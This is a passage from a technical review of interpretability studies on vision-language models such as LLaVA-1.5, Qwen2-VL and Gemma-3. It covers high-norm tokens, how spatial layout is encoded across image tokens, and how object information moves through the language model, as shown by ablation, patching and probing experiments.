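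LLaVA-1.5 uses the CLIP L/14 encoder at 336 pixels, one of three CLIP models that Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) study in *Beyond Semantics*. They took two crops of the same picture, one shifted by a single patch, and compared the patches that both crops contain. The pixels in those patches are identical, yet the high-norm tokens appear in different places. Turning the class token's attention map for one crop into the map for the other requires moving the attention on high-norm tokens 5.2 patches on average, compared with 1.5 for ordinary tokens. A high-norm token at a given patch therefore indicates very little about that patch.

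Ro and colleagues then analyzed the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They called a feature local if its activity stays on the same content when the crop shifts, and global if it does not. In LLaVA's encoder, global features are about 19 times as active on high-norm tokens as on ordinary ones. Local features are also more active on high-norm tokens in this encoder, but less active on them in the other two CLIP models. Ro and colleagues think LLaVA's encoder has local features for plain background that are also active on its high-norm tokens.

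When Ro and colleagues subtracted the local features from this encoder's patch vectors, the accuracy of an ImageNet probe rose from 80.7 to 82.9%, so what remains must contain plenty of information about the subject of the picture. But a feature that moves when the crop shifts doesn't necessarily describe the picture, and some of the global features respond most to images with little in common.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose instead that high-norm tokens store texture and background structure. They also trained sparse autoencoders and had a vision-language model describe the image patches where each feature was most active. For high-norm tokens, the descriptions were mostly about background and texture. But the model was describing the pixels under each token, and high-norm tokens lie on plain background,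 so it would probably have given such descriptions whatever the tokens store. A bigger problem is that the study used the top 2.37% of tokens by norm at layer 8 of DINOv2-Small, a model in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found a distinct high-norm group. Varma and colleagues probably analysed ordinary background tokens with slightly larger norms, so their hypothesis remains untested on tokens from a distinct high-norm group.

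### Whether the language model needs them

An encoder can write a summary that the language model never uses. For naming objects and drawing boxes, the ablations suggest that LLaVA-1.5 has little use for it. Replacing the high-norm tokens spoiled at most about 5% of its answers in Neo and colleagues' experiment. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced every token whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is about 1% of LLaVA's tokens:

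| Model | Localization, before and after | Naming, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 35.3% → 35.1% | 58.1% → 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.0% → 46.5% | 65.3% → 65.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.6% → 72.6% | 83.3% → 83.4% |

Replacing 1% of the tokens at random changes the scores by similar amounts.

These results don't rule out that the high-norm tokens act as a backup, because the model can name an object without a summary when the object's own tokens are intact. The object ablations come close to testing this, since they remove the object's tokens and leave the summary. Whatever information the high-norm tokens hold about the object does not make up for the loss. However, the objects in those experiments were small on average, and a summary might include the main subject of an image but omit a fork. The models may also have used the high-norm tokens to name some of the objects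 they still got right. Replacing both sets of tokens at once would show how much the high-norm tokens contribute.

A result from Jiang and colleagues extends this beyond objects. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a related model, they moved the high norms to an extra token in the encoder and did not pass that token to the language model. The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The encoder could still use the extra token, so some of its content may have returned to the patches, but the language model evidently doesn't need that content in a separate high-norm token.

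### Two opposite findings about LLaVA-1.5

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) view these tokens much more favourably in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. They call the tokens ViT sinks, after "attention sink", the usual name for a token that receives a lot of attention almost regardless of the input. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, most image tokens leave the encoder with a norm below 60, but typically three to five per image have a norm above 100. While the model writes its answer, each of these receives about 1.13% of the attention, roughly seven times the 0.15% that an ordinary image token receives. Other sinks arise inside the language model itself, and Luo and colleagues could tell the two groups apart because their largest values are in different dimensions.

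To find out what the tokens contain, they ran image tokens through the language model while blocking them from exchanging information, and collected the words it predicted from each. Over 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the high-norm tokens mostly gave words related to "cat" or "person", while ordinary tokens did so far less often. They also trained linear probes on the encoder's vectors, comparing the average of the high-norm tokens with the average of five random others:

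| Probe on CLIP's vectors | Five ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object class (10 classes) | 51.2% | 86.5% | 10% |
| Brightness (4 levels) | 36.1% | 65.3% | 25% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 44.7% | 55.5% | 25% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 29.5% | 31.0% | 25% |

So the high-norm tokens hold a lot of information about what is in the picture but almost none about where it is. The comparison with five random tokens slightly exaggerates their advantage, because all five may miss the object. A probe on the object's own tokens would be a stricter baseline.

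Finally, Luo and colleagues gave the language model either only the high-norm tokens or only the others, and tested it on 600 questions. GPT-4o had rated each question for how complex the image was and how much of the image the question concerned. The model did well with only the high-norm tokens on what they call global tasks, which have simple images. Removing those tokens improved its answers on local tasks, which have complex images and questions about details.

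In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and found nearly the reverse. They averaged the high-norm tokens of each picture and compared the averages across 1,000 pictures. The cosine similarity was always above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Because the averages are almost the same for every picture, they can hardly describe what any one picture shows. The researchers also report that the language model makes little use of these tokens, and that deleting them barely changes the average score over 12 benchmarks (52.8 against 52.7). They conclude that the tokens are redundant placeholders.

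### How far the findings can be reconciled

The two groups used different norm cutoffs: 100 for Luo and colleagues, and 75 in CLIP's last layer for Fan and colleagues. The difference in value probably doesn't matter much. Luo and colleagues describe a sharp drop in norm in the CLIP-based models, for example from 177.7 to 47.5 with nothing in between, and moving the cutoff between 80 and 120 barely affected two small models they trained. The choice of layer may matter more. LLaVA takes its vectors from the second-to-last layer, and Luo and colleagues suspect that high-norm tokens stand out less in the last one, so a cutoff in the last layer could select a somewhat different set of tokens.

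A large shared component could explain more of the conflict. Suppose every high-norm vector v is the sum of a part a that is the same for all pictures and a part d that depends on the picture. If the d's of two pictures are at right angles to a and to each other, and equally long, then

cosine = |a|² / (|a|² + |d|²)

and a cosine of 0.99 means that |d| is a tenth of |v|. For a vector with a norm of 177.7, the image-specific part could be as long as 17.8, more than a third of the length of the ordinary 47.5 vector in the same example. Fan and colleagues compared vectors after the projector, so these encoder norms only illustrate the scale, but there is room for a description of the picture inside a vector that looks constant. Averaging the tokens of each picture first would also hide any differences between them.

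A linear probe can still use the small part, because the shared part adds the same amount to every score and the probe's constant term cancels it. That fits the 86.5% on object class. It may also explain why the two attempts to read words from the tokens gave different results. Fan and colleagues looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the raw vector and got "igh", a meaningless fragment, which would be expected if the shared part dominates. Luo and colleagues ran the tokens through all the layers of the language model, which could have amplified the small part, and got "cat".

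The image-specific part is harder for the language model to use, though, because it is so small. The model's layers rescale each incoming vector to a standard length but don't subtract what the vectors have in common, so the image-specific part remains a tenth of the whole unless a layer's weights happen to pick it out. The summary could therefore be easy for a probe to decode and still have little effect on the answer. Activation patching would test this by copying the high-norm tokens from a picture of a cat into a run on a picture of a bus and checking whether the answer changes.

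Differences between the tasks probably account for some of the rest. Giving the model only the high-norm tokens tests whether they are sufficient, while deleting them tests whether they are necessary. If the summary they hold is redundant, they would be sufficient but not necessary. On a simple picture, three to five tokens may well be enough. Some multiple-choice questions need little more than the text, so it would help to know how the model does on the same questions with no image, or with five ordinary tokens. The benchmarks also differ. Luo and colleagues drew their questions partly from ScienceQA and MathVista, which Fan and colleagues did not use, and from MME, which Fan and colleagues used only for its perception questions.

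Luo and colleagues tried to exploit the high-norm tokens, but this changed LLaVA's scores very little. They trained a version with a separate projector for these tokens and a mechanism that chooses which tokens to use for each question. For LLaVA 7B, the average over four general benchmarks rose from 56.6 to at most 56.8. The average rose more in one small model, TinyLLaVA with the Phi-2 language model, from 48.6 to 54.3. They also tried moving the high-norm tokens to the front of the image token sequence, where the causal mask lets all later image tokens attend to them. That raised Molmo's MathVista score from 49.4 to 51.2, but scores on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, fell in three of the four models.

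The disagreement about attention is harder to resolve. Jiang and colleagues' attention maps for LLaVA-Llama-3-8B show high-norm tokens as bright spots, which supports Luo and colleagues. But these tokens are so few that they receive little attention in total, even at seven times the ordinary rate. Four of them at 1.13% each receive about 4.5%, while some 570 ordinary tokens at 0.15% each receive close to 90%. An attention weight also measures only how much of a token's value vector is passed on. If that vector is short, or nearly the same in every picture, even a high weight can pass on almost no information about this particular picture. The deletion results are therefore better evidence on whether LLaVA-1.5 needs these tokens, and they agree across three groups of researchers. Luo and colleagues' probes are good evidence that the summary exists.

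### Sink, dead and alive tokens

High-norm tokens are only a small share of the image tokens that Fan and colleagues consider dispensable. They grouped LLaVA's image tokens by similarity after the projector and distinguished three types. Sink tokens are the high-norm tokens from the encoder together with those that become attention sinks in the language model. Dead tokens make up about 30% of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, or some 170. Like sink tokens, they are nearly the same from picture to picture, but they are far from any word vector and together receive less than 8% of the attention. The remaining tokens, about 60%, are called alive because they differ between pictures and lie closer to word vectors.

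Fan and colleagues then deleted each type of token from LLaVA-1.5 7B. The box scores below are the share of described objects for which the model's box overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text | Boxes | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| High-norm tokens from the encoder | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
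| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many random tokens from the rest | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

(The paper's detailed results put the box score without the encoder's high-norm tokens at 54.4 rather than 53.8, which makes no difference to the argument.)

More surprisingly, deleting dead tokens, almost a third of the image's total, barely changes three of the scores and raises the box score by 3.7 points. Deleting the same number of the remaining tokens lowers the box score by 5.5 points. The gain may come from removing distractions, as Fan and colleagues suggest, but the experiment does not show how. The score on general questions falls by only 1.5 points even when most of the deleted tokens are alive, which fits the earlier finding that random replacement does little harm.

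Some of this may be specific to LLaVA's encoder. Fan and colleagues found the same clusters in LLaVA-1.5 13B, which uses the same CLIP model, but found no such repetition in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. In InternVL2.5-4B, Luo and colleagues had to lower their cutoff to 35 to find any high-norm tokens, and these received about three times the attention of ordinary tokens, rather than seven times.

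## Why layout is spread more widely than identity

Replacing the tokens on and around a small object usually makes LLaVA-1.5 miss it, so much of the information about what the object is must be in those tokens. Information about its position relative to other objects is spread more widely. In several models, background tokens far from an object affect whether the answer is "left" or "right", and one model still gives the correct relation without an object's own tokens. This is probably because the encoder marks every patch with its position, including blank ones, while only the patches covering an object show what it is.

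### Swapping squares and swapping strips

Much of the evidence comes from Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, a revised version of *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning*. They drew three colored squares in a row or a column and asked what color the square on a given side of the middle one was. They repeated the experiments with other shapes, small pictures of objects, and composites of photographs from What's Up, which shows the same household objects in different arrangements. They tested Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B), Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B.

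Cui and colleagues first trained linear probes on the projector's output to label the tokens on the squares as left, middle or right. After training on 90 pictures, the probes made almost no mistakes on 30 new ones. The researchers then ran the probes on the background, and most of the blank tokens above and below each square got the same label as the square. The labels formed vertical strips, or horizontal ones when the squares were in a column.

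To find out whether the model uses the strips, they swapped tokens between two pictures. Suppose the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, and the prompt is "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The correct answer is red. A second picture shows the same squares in reverse order. The experimenters copy the tokens of its right strip into the left strip of the first picture, and the tokens of its left strip into the right strip. Red replaces red and blue replaces blue, so the colors stay where they were, and only the position that the encoder wrote into the tokens changes:

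| Place in the first picture | Color before and after | Encoder's position before | Encoder's position after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | red | left | right |
| Middle | green | middle | middle |
| Right | blue | right | left |

After the swap, a model should still answer red if it relies on where the tokens sit in its input, but blue if it relies on the information the encoder put in them. Qwen2-VL-7B switched to blue, whether Cui and colleagues swapped the tokens at the input or in any layer up to the 24th. When they swapped only the tokens on the red and blue squares and left the background alone, the answer did not reliably change.

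The squares' own tokens contain position information despite the failed swap, since the probes read it from them almost perfectly. After that swap, the squares and their backgrounds carry conflicting position information, and the backgrounds have far more tokens. In Qwen2-VL the picture is a grid of 12 by 12 tokens, each square covers 2 by 2 of them, and a strip is 4 tokens wide. Swapping two squares replaces 8 tokens, while swapping two strips replaces 96 of the 144. This leaves only the middle strip, which is too small for a control swap of equal size. The result is more specific in Gemma-3-4B, where a strip is only as wide as a square and two strips make up 96 of 256 tokens.

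Two models differ from this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips has no effect at the input but does have one from layer 1 onward. Its encoder also sends features directly to the first layers of the language model, which explains the delay. In Pixtral-12B, the swap works only in layers 8 to 17, and less clearly for most vertical arrangements. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model determines the order largely by itself. Pixtral answers only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, while the other four models answer at least 98% correctly.

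### Order or just columns

A simpler explanation for the strips is that the left square is always in the same columns in these pictures, so a probe can learn to recognize the columns without learning anything about squares. It would then label every token in those columns "left", even in an empty picture.

Cui and colleagues tested this by shifting the row of squares. In one layout the squares are further to the left and in the other further to the right, and the rightmost square of the first layout is exactly where the leftmost square of the second is. The column alone can't reveal whether a square at that shared place is first or last. They trained one set of probes on both layouts together and another on the left layout only, which they then tested on the right layout:

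| Encoder layer | Gemma-3-4B, both layouts | Gemma-3-4B, new layout | Qwen2-VL-7B, both layouts | Qwen2-VL-7B, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 2% | 99.9% | 49% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 8% | 99.2% | 59% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 9% | 98.4% | 60% |

A probe that uses only the columns can get five of the six cases right, or 83%, because it has to guess only at the shared place. Gemma's 80.8% at layer 0 is close to that. By layer 10 both models are above 99%, so the tokens on the squares contain the squares' order as well as their column. But a probe trained on a single layout, like those that produced the strips, relies heavily on columns. In Gemma, its accuracy on the new layout is far below the 33% expected from guessing.

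The timing also suggests that the strips largely reflect column position. Gemma's encoder adds a position vector to each patch at the start, and the strips are already present at layer 0, before any patch has attended to another, so a background token cannot yet contain information about a square. Qwen2-VL's encoder introduces position only through attention, and its strips form over the first five to ten layers.

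The probes trained on both layouts were tested only on the squares, so they don't show whether the background also contains the objects' order. A further swap between shifted and mirrored layouts made order and absolute position predict different colors. The models gave substantial probability to both colors, so they seem to use both order and absolute position. The exception was Gemma with vertical arrangements, where swapping the encoder's output did not change the answer.

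Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, provide better evidence about the background. They used pairs of synthetic pictures in which two objects trade places, changing the correct answer from, for example, "left" to "right". They then copied image tokens from the first picture into the model's run on the second and checked whether the answer "left" returned. A background token's column is the same in both pictures, so if background tokens encoded only their column, copying them would add nothing, and copying the tokens inside the two objects' bounding boxes should be enough to restore the answer.

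In LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, copying all image tokens restored the answer almost completely, copying only the strips through both objects did worse, and copying only the boxes around the objects did worse still. The background must therefore contain some information about which object is where. The boxes may have missed some partly covered patches at the objects' edges, which could explain why the strips did better than the boxes, but not why the tokens outside the strips also matter.

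Song and colleagues also copied tokens in the other direction, from the second picture into the first, and counted how often the answer changed to "right". Averaged over all layers, including late ones where image tokens matter little, the rates were:

| Tokens copied | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Objects and their strips | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

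The strips account for about half of the effect in LLaVA-1.6 and much less in the other two models, so the layout information is spread beyond them.

### The encoder's position code

If layout comes from the encoder's position code, changing the code should change the answer even when the picture stays the same. A different group, Enhao Cui and colleagues, tested this on photographs from CV-Bench, a set of visual questions. In an image W patches wide, they changed each patch's column number w to W − 1 − w, so that the encoder processed every patch as if it were in the mirrored column. They then compared the answers with those the model gave when the image itself was flipped:

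| Model | Same answer as for the flipped image, code mirrored | Same answer, code unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.6% | 6.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 84.3% | 19.8% |

Mirroring the column numbers in the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image. This evidence is weak for Qwen2.5-VL, because the edit barely alters its attention computation, but stronger for InternVL3, where the edit has a considerable effect on that computation.

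When only two answers are possible, any disturbance that confuses the model also flips some of its answers. The group therefore shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that kept the two objects in order changed 19 to 50% of the answers, depending on the model, while those that reversed them changed 60 to 74%. The objects' order in the code clearly matters, but some of the effect comes from disruption.

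In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect comes from the four encoder layers in which every patch can attend to every other, and mostly from the last of them. These layers can combine an object's content with its position and spread the result across the image. This would explain why background tokens hold information about more than their own column, although the experiment only shows which layers need the position code.

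### How the language model rebuilds the order

Kelly Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's layout information from the image tokens to test what the language model could do without it. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same color that stood alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty picture. This kept each square's color but made its tokens look as if they came from the middle.

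On the questions about squares, where guessing gives 33%, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B. With pictures of objects instead of squares, accuracy was 43% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 19% in Qwen2-VL-2B, which is below chance. Some of the loss may come from contradictory rather than missing information, since three squares can't all be in the middle.

Cui and colleagues then repeated the swap on these altered inputs, using only the squares' tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer switched when they swapped the tokens in layers 11 to 20, but not earlier or later. The language model had therefore rebuilt the order on the object tokens. The only remaining clue was where the tokens sat in the input, so the model presumably used their sequence and position numbers. The rebuilt information encoded which square came first but hardly anything about absolute position.

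Enhao Cui and colleagues found traces of the same ability on photographs. Removing the encoder's column code lowered left-right accuracy to about 50% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B. Mirroring both the sequence and the position numbers in the language model then changed about 30% of the answers that still followed the image. These estimates are rough because only 47 such answers remained in the first model and 44 in the second.

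It is unclear how much the models use this ability when the encoder's layout is intact, since removing the layout may have activated a backup that is normally idle. The original swap suggests that the language model's own ordering has little influence in Qwen2-VL, because the answer matched the encoder's layout even though the tokens' positions in the input implied the opposite answer.

### Amplifying the order on photographs

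Kelly Cui and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers about COCO photographs by strengthening the encoder's layout information. A linear probe has a direction for each label, such as "left" or "right". They added these directions to every image token, with a strength between 1 and 15, and asked the model again whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it for both orders of the two options.

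This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. But these figures use the best strength for each question, which requires knowing the correct answer. With one strength for all questions, the method corrected 27% of Gemma's failures and 43% of Qwen's.

The researchers also reran the whole test at strength 6, including the questions the models had originally answered correctly. Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma-3-4B improved only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the change made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong. At the same strength, scores on seven tests unrelated to layout fell by up to 5 points.

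How the method works is less clear than the name "amplification" suggests. It adds the same vector to every image token, so the addition alone can't indicate which object is on the left. It might make later layers more sensitive to layout, or it might just favor one of the answers. If a model answers "right" too often, adding a vector that favors "left" would correct many of its failures, while a random vector would not have the same effect. In a related test on "on" and "under", 53 of Gemma's 55 failures had the same correct answer, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

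A probe trained on horizontal arrangements classified vertical positions with only 60% accuracy, yet it corrected 33% of Qwen2-VL-2B's vertical failures, almost as many as a vertical probe (35%). Cui and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a code for "first" and "second", but the result could also come from a more general effect on the answer. The experiment shows that the probe directions affect answers about photographs, but the swaps are stronger evidence that those answers depend on layout information spread across the background.

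### Relations after an object's tokens are gone

If layout is spread across the picture, a model should still be able to compare two objects' positions after losing one object's tokens. In their ablations on What's Up photographs, Liu and colleagues asked for the relation between the two objects, with four options, as well as for the boxes. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the results were:

| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Box around the first object | Relation |
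|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| First object | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| First object and one ring | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Random | 6.7% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| Second object and one ring | 10.2% | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Random | 10.2% | 83.6% | 95.1% |

Removing the first object's tokens barely lowers relation accuracy. Removing the ring as well lowers it by 6.4 points in total, about 5 points more than removing the same number of random tokens. The ring therefore holds some information about the relation, but most correct answers stay correct without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a rough layout but not the exact edges of the objects.

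The experiment replaced only one object at a time, so there are other explanations. If the remaining object is in the right half of the picture, the missing one is probably to its left, and the model can guess the relation from that alone. Replacing both objects at once would remove this clue.

The block of average tokens may also still mark the object's position. Even if the model can't tell from the block that it replaced a cup, the question mentions a cup, so the model could guess that the cup was there. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where the outline of a masked area can reveal that it contained sunglasses.

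Liu and colleagues' attention knockout fits this explanation. When they stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object tokens in every layer, relation accuracy fell towards chance in LLaVA-1.5 13B, and in Qwen2.5-VL 7B it fell more than when they blocked random tokens. Unlike a knockout, replacing the object tokens with average tokens leaves something at the object's position that the question's tokens can attend to. However, the replaced tokens can also collect layout information from other image tokens inside the language model, and the knockout stops later tokens from reading that information too.

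A better test would edit the object out of the photograph and replace its tokens with those from the same place in the edited version, which would show ordinary background instead of a conspicuous block. Liu and colleagues had such edited photographs, which they used to select their data. If the model still gave the right relation between two objects after both were replaced this way, the information would have to come from the surrounding tokens.

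The stability of LLaVA-1.5 7B in the same experiment is uninformative, because the model answered only 24.8% of the four-option questions correctly before any replacement, which is about chance. The four-option format may be the cause, since Song and colleagues measured 85.4% for the same model on What's Up when each question offered only two relations. Repeating the experiment with two options could show whether LLaVA's relation answers survive replacement as well as Qwen2.5-VL's do.

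### Location codes on the question's words

Layout information affects the answer through the question's words as well as the image tokens, as Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They asked about a COCO photograph and its mirror image, and swapped vectors between the two runs. Left-right answers changed when they swapped the image tokens in early layers or the text tokens in later ones. In a narrow band of middle layers, swapping only the words that name the objects was enough to change the answer.

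To isolate the location information, they placed computer-generated objects at 16 positions in a 4 by 4 grid, over various backgrounds. They recorded the vector on the word for the object, such as "bottle", and subtracted that word's average over all positions, which removes most of what the word itself means. They then averaged over the N objects:

code(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ [xₒ(i, j) − mean of xₒ over all 16 positions]

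xₒ(i, j) is the vector on the word for object o when the object is at position (i, j). The location codes derived from these vectors form a rough grid, with the vector for the word "left" near the codes for the left side. A linear map from the model's position code to these location codes explains at least 85% of their variance. This suggests that attention copies position information from the object's image tokens to its name in the question.

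When Kang and colleagues replaced one location code with its mirror image, about 64% of answers flipped (the median across 11 models). Random vectors of the same length flipped 29.5%. Both kinds of edit were scaled to five times the length of the original vector, which may be why even random ones flipped so many answers.

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports tighter controls on ten models. Editing the vertical direction, or words other than the object's name, had almost no effect on horizontal answers. Song and colleagues link the image tokens to the object words more directly. When they swapped the image tokens between pictures, the location information on the object words changed, and so did many of the answers.

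In the three-square experiments, by contrast, image tokens still affected the answer in late layers. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* attributes the difference to the questions. Kang and colleagues name two objects and ask for their relation, while Kelly Cui and colleagues describe a position and ask for the color of the object there, which the model must still look up in the image. In the patching experiment with conflicting text and image tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B nearly always named the object that the image tokens showed, but its answers about relations followed the text tokens in 98% of synthetic pictures and 91% of natural ones.

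## Whether object information moves between image tokens inside the language model

The ablations at the language model's input show where the encoder put information about an object, but not where that information moves afterwards. In every layer of the language model, an image token can attend to the image tokens before it, so information about a dog could spread to the tokens for the lawn below it or collect in a few tokens near the end of the sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, naming an object seems to depend little on these transfers, while drawing a box around it depends on them a good deal. Some models with a different kind of encoder send much of the image information through a single token.

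### Words decoded from the image tokens

Neo and colleagues followed LLaVA-1.5's image tokens through the layers with the logit lens, which returns the output word closest to a token's current vector. They used 170 COCO photographs of large objects, about half as wide as the picture and a third as high. In the best layer for each picture, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the name of its class. An object of that size covers roughly 96 of the 576 tokens, so about 23 decoded correctly. The best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33. Because the researchers chose it separately for each picture, the share in any fixed layer is probably lower. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the same procedure gave 6.5% on 253 photographs, with the best layer averaging 25.1 out of 29.

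Fan and colleagues used a nearest-word method, which compares a token's vector with the vectors that represent words at the language model's input and returns the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. The logit lens instead finds the word a vector is closest to producing. In their analysis, mainly of LLaVA-1.5 7B, about 2% of object tokens matched the object's label at the input. The share rose over the next few layers and settled at about 10% after layer 7. They counted every token inside the object's bounding box, including background in the corners, so their shares are not directly comparable with the logit-lens figures.

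Even when few object tokens match the label, the others may still contain information about the object. At the input, only 2% of object tokens match, yet replacing the object tokens there makes LLaVA-1.5 miss most objects. The scoring is also strict, because a token can describe its patch well and still count as a failure. Neo and colleagues found tokens that decoded to "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross" on a patterned sweater, and to "look" and "gaz" on a child's face. None of these match if the label is "person". Other tokens decoded to the right concept in Chinese or Korean.

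A single vector can also hold several properties, but only one of them can be the top word. Fan and colleagues drew small objects that each fit into one patch, and asked the model for the object's name, its color and how many there were. The model recognized only six objects, but for five of those it also gave the right color and number.

The rise from 2% to 10% could also have happened without content moving between tokens. A feed-forward step changes each token separately, so it could turn what a token already holds into something closer to a word.

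One experiment hints that information does move between image tokens. In a photograph of a bunch of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, which may be counts of the apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens with average ones, the model's description stayed the same, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions. An average token contains nothing about this particular picture, so if the numbers are counts, the language model must have produced them from other image tokens. But average tokens on plain background might decode to numbers in any picture. Repeating the replacement on pictures with different numbers of apples would show whether the decoded numbers follow the count.

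### Blocking the token that gives the answer

Attention knockout tests transfers more directly. Neo and colleagues applied it to their open questions, where LLaVA-1.5 predicts the object's name from the final token, the "a" of "It is a". They stopped that token from reading chosen image tokens over a span of layers and measured how many of the originally correct answers survived:

| Layers with the block | Object tokens | Object tokens and one ring | All other image tokens |
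|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 5–14 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 11–20 | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| 15–24 | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| 21–31 | 93% | 89% | 98% |
| All | 82% | 67% | 82% |

The final token seems to get information about the object mostly in the middle and late layers. When Neo and colleagues blocked everything except the object and its ring in layers 1 to 10, 12% of the answers were lost. They take this as a sign that the model processes context early. But the block also removes several hundred tokens at once, so the loss may simply come from disrupting the attention step.

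When the final token is blocked from reading the object and its ring in every layer, 67% of answers survive, compared with 13% after replacement at the input. Two indirect routes could account for the 54-point difference. The words between the image and the final token can read the object and pass its name on, and so can any image tokens that come after the object in raster order. Replacement at the input closes both routes. Blocking any limited span of layers does less damage than the full block because the final token can still read the object in the other layers.

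Copies of the object information that the encoder left outside the ring cannot explain the gap, because both treatments leave those copies intact. Some of the gap may not come from a transfer between tokens, since a block of average tokens could disrupt the model in a way that blocking attention does not.

The causal mask can help separate the two indirect routes. An object in the top row has more than 550 later image tokens that could receive its information, while an object in the bottom row has at most 23. If other image tokens were an important route, the full block should reduce performance less for objects near the top of the picture.

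### The route through the question

There is good evidence that words after the image can carry the names of objects. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 COCO photographs while stopping the words of the description from reading any image token in any layer. Visual content could then reach the description only through the text of the request, "describe the image". GPT-4 listed the objects in the new description and in the original one, and the researchers compared the lists with the F1 score:

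F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the original, and recall is the share of objects in the original that also appear in the new one. The score was 0.4, and the practical maximum is about 0.8 because GPT-4 sometimes matches the lists incorrectly. LLaVA-1.5 7B showed the same trends.

The blocked descriptions kept the main subject but lost many details. One mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel it was standing on, and another mentioned a person in sunglasses but not the phone in the person's hands. Normally the model seems to read such details directly from the object tokens. For 231 details that the block had removed, Kaduri and colleagues checked where attention from the corresponding words fell in an unblocked run. In the best middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within one token of it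 almost 73% of the time.

They also tried the reverse, letting the description's tokens attend to the image but not the request. The F1 score fell to zero, which they interpret as proof that the request holds a compressed version of the picture. But the model's output was an apology that it could not describe images, so it may not have detected that there was an image. The request's tokens would need very little visual information to prevent that.

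A further test shows that the tokens of a general request store little information about objects. Kaduri and colleagues kept the processed tokens of "describe the image", discarded the image tokens, and asked yes/no questions about whether certain objects were present. Accuracy was 56.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was 98.3% with the full image and 91.7% with the request plus the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention. A question such as "What is on the bed?" is about a particular place, so its tokens probably store more about the object there than the tokens of a general request do.

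In LLaVA-1.5, object information may reach the question's words first and the final token a little later, both through those words and directly from the object's image tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all text tokens after the image from attending to the object, the damage was greatest in the early to middle layers. Neo and colleagues blocked only the final token, which had the most effect between layers 15 and 24. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used questions about famous people and places, and found that in LLaVA the flow of information from a phrase such as "this director" to the final token was strongest in layers 16 and 17. However, the tasks differ, and nobody has traced the whole sequence on one set of questions.

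### How much other image tokens take over

The block that Schaumlöffel and colleagues used closes the route through the question. If it covers every layer, the object's content can reach the answer only through other image tokens. Let B be the accuracy under that block and A the accuracy after replacing the object tokens at the input. Other image tokens can read the object in the first case but not in the second, so

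content taken over by other image tokens ≤ B − A, approximately

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, A is 19.4% for naming and 5.9% for boxes. If naming accuracy under the full block were 30%, for instance, transfers between image tokens could account for at most about 11 percentage points. This bound is approximate and probably too high, because the average tokens may themselves reduce accuracy and make A too low.

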